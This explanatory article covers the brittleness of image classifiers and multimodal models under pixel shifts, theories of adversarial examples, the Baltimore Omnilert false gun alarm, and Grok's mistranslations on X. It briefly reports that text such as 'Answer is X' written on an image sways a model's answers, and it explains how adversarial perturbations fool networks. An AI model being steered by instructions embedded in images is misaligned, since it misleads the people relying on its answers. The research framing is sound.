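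Correcting the labels of a harder test set changes the scores surprisingly little if the correction removes wrong labels as well as adding missing ones. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested scored 62.5%. Adding ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers raised this to 70.5%, but the classifier still got credit for naming objects that weren't there. Guo then accepted only ReImageNet's labels and left out pictures with no valid class. On the remaining pictures, the score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no classifier in the top ten moved by more than two places.

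## The same photograph moved by one pixel

A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may label it differently when the photograph moves by a single pixel, a change no viewer would notice. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often this happens in six classifiers trained on ImageNet. All six were convolutional networks, the standard design at the time. Such a network slides small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it should recognise a dog's ear equally well wherever the ear appears.

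Each classifier received 1,000 ImageNet pictures in two versions that differed by one pixel. In one test, Azulay and Weiss cut a square out of the photograph, then cut it again one pixel further along the diagonal. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a larger black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the answer changed for three of the network designs, two of which they tested in versions from two software packages:

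| Network | Package | Moved crop | Moved small picture |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Every picture in a test was shifted in the same way, with no search for a shift that would cause errors, so these rates are for an arbitrary small shift rather than the worst one.

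Some of the changes may be harmless, since a switch from "laptop" to "notebook" counts as a changed answer even when both names fit the picture. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how far the probability of the top class moved. For the Keras version of ResNet50, it moved by an average of 9.3 percentage points when the small picture shifted. In the earlier example of "monitor" at 55% and "screen" at 45%, a change of just over five points was enough to change the answer.

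### Why one pixel matters

Convolutional networks shrink the picture in stages to save computation, and this makes them sensitive to position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains the problem with a single row of eight numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common shrinking step, divides the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into pairs and keeps the larger number from each, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted one place to the left and its first number is moved to the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no stripes.

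The problem comes from keeping only every second number, not from taking the larger number in each pair. If the network took the larger number from every neighbouring pair in the original row, including overlapping pairs, it would get 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this longer row would move along with the picture. Keeping every second number gives 0, 1, 0, 1 when starting from the first and 1, 1, 1, 1 when starting from the second, so a shift of one place changes which half of the numbers is kept.

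A shift of two places gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the same stripes moved by one. The output therefore keeps its pattern when the shift is a multiple of the spacing between the positions the network keeps. Each further shrinking stage widens that spacing. According to Azulay and Weiss, the spacing reaches 60 pixels in each direction in the InceptionResNetV2 network, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the result intact.

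Zhang's fix is to smooth the row before skipping positions. Each number becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so the longer row turns into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second number now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These still differ, but both add up to 3, whereas the unsmoothed versions added up to 2 and 4. The equal totals matter because many networks finish by averaging over all positions.

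On ImageNet, smoothing made ResNet50 give the same answer to two differently shifted versions of a picture 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, depending on the strength of the filter. Doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. ResNet50's accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though smoothing discards fine detail.

In Azulay and Weiss's own tests on smoothed networks, moving a small picture on a black background still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the steps that follow the smoothing. In their example, a single bright point, smoothed and then thinned out, becomes either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0 depending on its position. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step removes every value of 5 or less, only the 6 in the second row remains.

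### What networks learn from shifted training pictures

Developers usually train classifiers on randomly placed crops, so the same photograph appears in many positions, always with the same label. Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches a network to ignore position mainly in pictures that resemble the training data.

ImageNet's photographs strongly tend to be composed in similar ways. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre, so a network can fit all of them without learning to recognise a small terrier in the corner of a field. When test pictures filled most of the frame, as they do in training, a one-pixel shift changed about 10% of the answers. When the pictures shrank to about 100 pixels, the rate for the newer networks rose to about 30%.

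Size mattered, but so did similarity to the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss compared each test picture with the ten most similar training pictures, using only ordinary crops. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for pictures with close matches, but it did nearly 30% of the time for those with the poorest matches. Three different networks trained on the same photographs had similar rates, which suggests that the difference comes from their shared training data.

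Adding shrunken and shifted pictures to the training data helped mostly with pictures altered in the same way, much as training on keyboard errors did little for natural misspellings. The only complete fix found was a network that never skips positions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was about as accurate as a normal network, at around 80%, and shifts had no effect on it. However, it needs too much computation for large pictures.

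### Shifts in newer models

Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested a transformer called XCiT-Small on ImageNet. Its label stayed the same for 91.4% of pictures after a random shift of whole pixels. Its accuracy was 82.0% on unmoved pictures, but only 70.9% when a picture counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly at every shift tested.

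Michaeli and Soudry then rebuilt the network with smoothing at each step that needed it, and replaced other parts that depended on absolute position. The new network gave the same answer after a shift 99.5% of the time and scored 81.3% at the worst shift. It lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but it needs more computation. In their shifts, pixels that left one edge came back at the other. A moving camera brings new scenery into the frame, and this design does not remove the difference that makes.

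Multimodal models have the same weakness. In one case, a model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture moved two pixels to the left. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, who report it, note that the probability of "yes" swung widely and did not merely cross 50% by a little. They moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and asked the same question each time:

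| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Pictures affected by at least one shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |

If the changes fell on pictures at random, eight shifts with an 8% chance each would affect about half the pictures. The actual figure for GPT-4o is 19%, so the changes must be concentrated on certain pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to be right about a picture when their answer stayed the same. A program could therefore ask about several shifted copies and flag any disagreement as a possible error.

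A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when small shifts change many of its answers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from a newer generation, and found that shifts changed its answer for 16.8% of pictures. Of these changes, 694 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse, so the total number of right answers barely changed. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable under shifts.

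At least one of the tested changes altered the model's answer for 37.6% of pictures. This figure overstates the effect of harmless edits, because the changes included writing text such as "Answer is X" across the picture. That text altered 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random strings and 4.3% for an empty box, so the model was partly responding to an instruction.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast altered those numbers enough to lower the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

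GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-VL-2B is small, so the leading models of 2026 may be steadier. *THEMIS* (2026), a test of whether models can spot manipulated pictures in scientific papers, reports that JPEG compression lowered the score of a later model, GPT-5, from 72.7 to 48.9 on pictures with one part copied and pasted elsewhere. But compression can erase the fine traces that reveal such editing, so the drop is only limited evidence that GPT-5 would confuse a dog with a cat.

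### Adversarial examples

A one-pixel shift is the same for every picture, whereas an adversarial example contains a change chosen for one picture. The change is too small for a person to see, but it makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have found such changes for highly accurate classifiers, and a change designed for one network often works on others that have different designs and were trained on different pictures.

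Many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's scores, which helps explain how an invisible change to a picture can have such a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a simple classifier's weights for two classes differ by an average of 0.01 per number, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the difference between the two scores by about 5.9 if all the changes favour the same class. That would overturn the margin of 4.6 from the earlier example in which annotators split 99 to 1. If the changes were random, most would cancel out, and the difference would typically move by only about 0.015. A network can therefore classify pictures well despite random speckles and still misclassify them after a carefully chosen change of the same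 size.

This shows that such changes are possible, but not why training produces networks so vulnerable to them. Two of the main explanations are wrong labels in the training data and patterns in that data that are real but easily disturbed.

### Wrong labels and pockets of error

Large networks can fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new pictures. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue that fitting wrong labels can make a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. If a network has learned to answer "dog" for a mislabelled picture of a cat, a small change to a similar, correctly labelled picture of a cat may be enough to make it answer "dog" for that one too.

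They turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose that a share c₁ of all pictures falls into N clusters, each so tight that any two pictures in it differ by no more than a small distance r. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- Each cluster contains at least a share c₂/N of all pictures.
- All the pictures in a cluster truly belong to one class.
- Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.
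- The network fits every training label.

Let m be the number of training pictures and δ the risk that the conclusion fails. If

m ≥ (N / (η c₂)) × ln(N / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, a change no larger than r can produce a wrong answer for at least a share c₁ of all pictures.

The proof bounds the chance that some cluster has no mislabelled training picture. A random training picture falls in a given cluster and has a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/N, so the chance that none of m random training pictures does is at most e^(−ηc₂m/N). Adding these chances over all N clusters gives at most δ once m is large enough. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled training picture, and every other picture in the cluster is within r of it.

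For example, suppose 100 equally large clusters contain 90% of all pictures, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9. If one label in 100 is wrong and the accepted risk is 5%, the formula requires 100 / (0.01 × 0.9) × ln(2,000), or about 84,500 training pictures. About 845 of them have wrong labels, including an average of between seven and eight in each cluster, which is enough to put at least 90% of all pictures within reach of an error. The network could still score almost perfectly on unaltered pictures, because the theorem doesn't specify the size of the pockets, and each could be a single point that no ordinary photograph ever hits.

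The assumptions about the clusters are strong. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the requirements that every cluster be well filled and contain only one class. Their version starts with any bounded region that contains a share c of all pictures, and N is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that covers it. If

m ≥ (8N / (c η)) × ln(2N / δ),

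then with probability at least 1 − δ, a change no larger than r produces a wrong answer for at least a share c/4 of all pictures. The network must still fit every label, and the errors must still be random. With the numbers from the example, the new formula requires about 737,000 training pictures and guarantees an effect on only 22.5% of pictures. The theorem applies much more widely, but it promises less and needs more data.

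Real pictures require an enormous number of balls. Even for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only 784 pixels per picture, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their formula would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ of them at a common setting for r. Experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also constructed a case in which a classifier fits a very large number of wrong labels and remains almost fully resistant, so a better proof would need more assumptions to close that gap. They conclude that something about the way neural networks learn must spread the damage from each wrong label well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

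The experiments fit the idea of pockets. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a growing share of MNIST's training pictures, the network's errors on pictures altered to fool it rose sharply, while its errors on ordinary test pictures rose much more slowly. In a simpler test with noisy copies of one "0" and one "1", the network's internal representations of most adversarial examples were close to those of training pictures of the same digit mislabeled as the other. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

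Assuming that label errors are random may exaggerate the danger, though. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as resistant as ones trained on the original labels, and clearly more resistant than ones trained with 9% random errors. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them, so the pockets affect few other pictures. ImageNet's wrong labels aren't random either, since many come from search terms or from species that look alike, and neither theorem covers them.

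### Real but brittle patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that classifiers are fragile because they use faint patterns that do help to identify objects. Suppose most photographs of cats contain a texture that makes alternate pixels 1% brighter, while most photographs of dogs contain the reverse. No person would notice, but a network trained only to be accurate would use the texture alongside ears and tails. Changing those pixels by 2% could then replace the cat texture with the dog texture.

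Their definition covers two classes, with the label y written as +1 or −1. A pattern detector f gives a number f(x) for each picture x. The detector is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is useful but brittle if that average falls below zero when each picture is given the allowed change that lowers y × f(x) the most.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10's training pictures imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned each to a new class, and then gave it the new class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They repeated the test on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes:

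| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version, in the last row, gives the stronger evidence. In the random version, the alterations could have added faint traces of the new class's visible features, and a follow-up that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that such traces account for a little of the accuracy. In the fixed version, every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so a classifier that learned from visible features would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns that people can't see, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

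*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This is more an objection to calling the patterns "real" features than to the experiment, which shows only that they help a classifier trained on labels.

### What each account explains

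The relabelling experiment is hard to explain with pockets, the small regions around a few mislabelled pictures. If the alterations had only moved pictures into these regions, the second classifier would have learned nothing about ordinary cats from them. Brittle patterns also explain why one change can cause errors in several networks, since networks trained on different photographs of cats would learn the same faint texture. Pockets don't explain this, because the networks would not share the same wrong labels.

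Brittle patterns, in turn, don't explain why adding random labels to MNIST made networks so much more fragile, since the digits and their patterns stayed the same. The pocket explanation predicts this increase in fragility. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) supports it with a later mathematical result showing that fitting noise greatly increases the harm from changes chosen to cause errors, even when the true rule is resistant to them.

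Neither group claims to have found the only cause. Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels would not be enough, because ordinary training also tends to produce class boundaries that are too simple to stay far enough from the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built adversarial examples that use no brittle patterns and that a new classifier could not learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights, and treats them as a separate type.

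Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a network on the worst small changes so that it learns to resist them. Under one account, this works because it discourages the network from relying on brittle patterns, and under the other, because it makes wrong labels harder to fit. After Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of MNIST's labels, a network trained this way failed to match the training labels of 997 pictures, 994 of which had randomised labels. But 15% of MNIST is thousands of pictures, so the network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

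The defence also makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. A rare picture with a correct label is hard to tell from a common one with a wrong label, so a network that doesn't learn from one tends not to learn from the other. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with protection against very small changes, and to 81.6% with protection against changes four times as large.

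Neither explanation is needed for errors caused by shifts. Even in a network trained on perfect labels, a one-pixel shift could change the output of max-pooling from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1. Sensitivity to position also affects adversarial examples in current multimodal models. *SmoothShift* (2026) describes an altered picture that LLaVA-1.5 answered incorrectly. Moving the picture by three pixels restored the right answer, but moving it by 14 did not. The model divides pictures into patches 14 pixels wide, so the longer move kept the alteration aligned with the patches. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, followed the same pattern. The alteration worked only while it lined up with the grid of patches, and a shift too small to see was often enough to disable it.

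## A school gun detector and a bag of crisps

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that searches security-camera footage for guns had flagged a bag of crisps in his hand. Three officials had looked at the picture, seen no gun and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. By contrast, nobody who could read Arabic had checked the translation before the arrest over a mistranslated greeting.

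The software comes from Omnilert, a security company based in Virginia. The school district introduced it in 2023 and had connected it to over 7,000 cameras by spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
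| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen had finished eating and put the empty bag in his pocket before the police came, The Baltimore Banner reported. Accounts differ on how the officers treated the three friends with him. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* says police detained all four and searched one. The students' lawsuit, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, says officers handcuffed and searched all four.

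### Explanations for the alert

An Omnilert spokesman blamed the unusual lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. In November 2025, Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand and said the bag alone had not triggered it, The Baltimore Banner reported. The object stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip or pocket. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) says the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective surface.

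These explanations describe the picture but don't prove which part of it raised the software's score. Someone could test this by running the software on copies of the picture with, for example, the bag painted out or the hand turned. Omnilert's training data aren't public, so the cause remains an inference.

### How an object detector works

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. An object detector finds things within the picture and outputs a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class and a score. The program reports only the boxes whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. The detector learns from pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. Training raises the scores of boxes that match the ones people drew and lowers the scores of boxes where people marked nothing.

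The usual measure of a match is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a person's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector's box is the same size but ten pixels too far to the right, they share 600 pixels and cover 1,000, a match of 0.6. If both boxes were half as wide and half as high, the same ten-pixel error would give a match of only 0.33.

Objects in security footage often take up few pixels. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of a school entrance, a handgun 20 centimetres long takes up about 19 pixels, and its trigger guard about three. With so little detail, a detector has to rely mostly on outline, brightness and the position of the hand. A hand holding a pistol hides much of the grip and leaves a short, dark shape sticking out, and a folded crisp packet can look the same. The packet's shiny surface may also reflect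 light much as metal does.

The bag may have closely resembled a gun, and according to the lawsuit, the software gave the alert a 90% confidence rating. If so, the score was well above the threshold, and a small change in lighting might not have altered the result.

A detector's scores depend on the proportions of guns and harmless objects in its training data, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that nine out of ten such alerts show a gun. Suppose the training data contained equal numbers of each, and the scores matched those proportions. A score of 90% would then mean that objects with this appearance were nine times as common among the guns as among the harmless objects. In a place where one handheld object in 1,000 was a gun, which is far more than in a school, an object with the same appearance would be a gun only about 0.9% of the time.

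### Missing boxes in the training data

People who label pictures for object detectors overlook many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used public collections. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday ones. Annotators marked every object they could find, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. Experts also checked a sample of pictures from each collection to estimate how many visible objects the old and new labels had missed:

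| Collection | Boxes before | Boxes after | Increase | Objects missed before | Objects missed after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Some of the added boxes reflect different labelling rules rather than mistakes. COCO sometimes uses one box for a whole group, and KITTI marks certain regions to be ignored, but Penquitt and colleagues labelled every object in both datasets.

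In COCO, missing boxes equalled 44.1% of the original number of boxes, badly placed boxes 21.0%, and boxes with the wrong class only 0.7%. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the figure for missing boxes fell to 7.3%, so small objects account for much of the problem. A handgun in the camera example would be well below 40 pixels.

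A missing box gives the detector contradictory examples. If one distant car has a box and a similar car beside it has none, training raises the score for the first and lowers it for the second, so the detector will probably overlook distant cars. If Omnilert's training data had the same fault, its software would be more likely to miss a distant gun than to mistake a crisp packet for one. Harmless objects wrongly labelled as guns, or too few pictures of people holding phones and snacks at the same angle, would explain a false alarm better. None of the four collections has a class for guns, so the study can't show whether Omnilert's data had any of these faults.

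### Why nearly every alert is false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when guns are rare. Suppose the cameras in a school district record 100,000 handheld objects a day, and the detector mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a gun. It then raises ten false alarms a day. If a visible gun appears once every 100 school days and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it, there will be about 1,100 false alarms for every gun it finds.

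Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also misses more guns. To put numbers on this, suppose the scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve, and the scores of guns follow another of the same width, centred five standard deviations higher. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

| Harmless objects flagged | False alarms per day | Visible guns missed | False alarms per gun found |
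|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3% | 10,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 23% | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 40% | 17 |

At the strictest setting, the district would get only one false alarm every ten school days, but the detector would miss two in five guns, and false alarms would still outnumber correct detections by 17 to one.

The figures from Baltimore County show a similar imbalance. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags required one. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but some of those alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

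In November 2023, the district's head of school safety said that three real guns had turned up in the county's schools so far that year, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). Omnilert detects only guns in plain view, but some of those three may have been in bags or under clothing.

The neighbouring Baltimore City district uses a different technology, walk-through scanners from Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% set off an alert. That is around 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. The city's schools said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

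Omnilert defends its preference for false alarms, telling WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*). In another lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. The student also says the company did not adequately disclose limits on what its cameras can detect, such as distance, lighting and a weapon's visibility. Neither claim has yet been proved. Lowering the threshold would catch a gun that the software scored slightly too low, but not one that no camera could see. Metal detectors could find hidden guns, but Baltimore County rejected them after a trial in three schools because they were expensive and hard to staff.

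### From a cancelled alert to an armed response

A gun detector that produces so many false alarms depends on people to reject them. If reviewers dismissed 96% of the ten daily false alarms in the example, only two would get through every five days. Omnilert's reviewers did not dismiss the picture of Allen, which the company told CBS News "closely resembled a gun" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). The software's flag may also influence a reviewer. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators shown a suggested class tended to accept it in some collections, though hardly at all in KITTI. Nobody has shown that this happened with Omnilert's reviewers, who reject most of what they see.

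The district's reviewers then made the right decision within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, partly because of how the district had set up the system. According to the complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, alerts approved by Omnilert's staff went to school administrators and police at the same time as the district's reviewers. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The district says administrators get these messages only for awareness.

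The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after contacting the police. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode it, but the district says she didn't know about it.

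The alert also became more definite as it passed from person to person. Three reviewers had dismissed the picture of an unclear object, but the responding officers received a report of a person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. A message such as "possible gun on camera, cancelled at 7:06" might have led to a phone call instead.

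The same system raised a false alarm at Parkville High, another school in the district, in 2025. Police went to the school and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part in both the alert and the principal's decision to report it. Software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups, for example if a camera shows less contrast between dark skin and a dark object. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would test for bias more directly.

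The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but couldn't confirm this because nobody gave them attendance records.

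In October 2025 Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent defended it in similar terms. Allen and his three friends sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Omnilert then apologised, saying that what happened to them "should not have happened" and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses the software in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The students want the court to stop the district from using it until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

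## Translations that say what the source does not: two errors on X

A translator can produce a claim that appears nowhere in the source text, whereas the gun detector misread an object that was in the picture. In 2026 the social network X showed users two such translations of politicians' posts, both produced by Grok, the large language model that X uses for translation. One replaced almost an entire message, and the other replaced a name.

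### A thank-you note that became an accusation

In January 2026 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, replied on X to Republic Day greetings from Mohamed Muizzu, the president of the Maldives. He wrote in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. The outlet behind Hindustan Times' *AI gone wrong* saw the faulty English version before X revised it, and Deccan Herald (2026) printed both versions. Their contents, in order, were:

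| Corrected translation | First translation |
|---|---|
| Thanks President Muizzu | Opens with "Sukuriyya, Raayithun Majlis" |
| Mentions India's 77th Republic Day | Mentions India's 77th Independence Day |
| Accepts Muizzu's congratulations and good wishes | Reports that the Maldives held celebrations and its government took part |
| Promises more joint work for the citizens of both countries | Links the government to "anti-India campaigns" |
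| Wishes all Maldivians a happy and prosperous future | Puts the government at the forefront of protests |

This is a detached translation, a fluent text with little or no connection to the source. A few traces of the original remain, such as "India" and "77th". *Sukuriyya* also resembles the Dhivehi word for "thank you", and *Raayithun Majlis* the name of the Maldivian parliament. A later sentence refers to "this Sukuriya government", so Grok seems to have left the word for "thank you" untranslated and then treated it as a name.

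NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* contains a much smaller error in its own English version of the post. In that version Modi offers greetings to Muizzu, while in the corrected translation he accepts them. The error reverses who greeted whom, but the reader still learns that the two leaders exchanged good wishes on Republic Day.

The invented text may have come from Grok's training data. India became independent in August 1947 and a republic in January 1950, so its 77th Independence Day fell in 2023 and its 77th Republic Day in 2026. A model trained on news from 2023 could have learned to follow "India's 77th" with "Independence Day", which would explain the wrong holiday. NDTV notes that relations between India and the Maldives have been tense at times, and news about the two countries may be the source of the invented protests. Grok's training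 data are not public, so both explanations are guesses.

Other errors with Dhivehi suggest that Grok handles the language badly, which is a simpler explanation than the deliberate propaganda some users suspected. The Maldivian news site SunOnline complained in *X gai online khabaruthakuge surukheethah nubaikoh tharujamaavanee keevve?* (2026) that X was turning its headlines into unrelated and sometimes obscene English. The headlines were in Dhivehi written with Latin letters, but X labelled them "translated from Estonian". Readers thought the site's staff had written the English and asked its editors to discipline them.

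According to SunOnline, Grok had little Dhivehi in its training data, so it misidentifies the language as Estonian and translates it as Estonian. Modi's post may have been mistranslated for another reason, especially if he used the Dhivehi script, which looks nothing like Estonian. But in both cases, the language has little text online, and the system produced fluent English instead of indicating that it couldn't translate the source.

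### The wrong prime minister

Until April 2026, X users had to press a button to see a translation. X then began translating posts automatically around the world (Shrivastava, 2026, *X gets Grok-powered auto translation, AI image editing tools*). Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, wrote that the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months" (quoted in Ratnam, 2026, *X introduces automatic post translation*). The software had therefore probably changed since January, and the two errors may have different causes.

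On 28 October the Japanese trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted in Japanese that he had met the visiting prime minister of Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman, and included photographs of the two of them. According to The Straits Times' *Lost in translation?*, X's English translation instead named Sheikh Hasina, a former prime minister who has lived in exile in India since an uprising in 2024. Akazawa told reporters that people in Bangladesh might think he did not know who their prime minister was.

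The same error had appeared a day earlier in the translation of a post by Yasutoshi Nishimura, a member of the Japanese parliament. His post began with the Japanese for "I held talks with Prime Minister Rahman of Bangladesh", and X's English version changed "Rahman" to "Hasina". The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported that Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini all kept "Rahman" when given Nishimura's text. The Japanese was therefore clear enough to translate. The comparison doesn't show that the other systems had information identifying Bangladesh's prime minister, because they only had to transliterate the name.

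These translations look very different from Modi's. The reports mention no other error in either post, and nothing in the English sounds odd. An English reader would correctly learn that a Japanese politician had met the leader of Bangladesh. Anyone who knew that Hasina had lost power might have suspected a mistake, but would probably have blamed the politician.

Outdated training data is a plausible cause. A language model learns from text collected up to some date, and for many years texts about the prime minister of Bangladesh named Hasina. If Grok had seen little text about Rahman in office, it would have strongly associated the title with Hasina. X did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, and no outsider has shown that outdated data caused the error.

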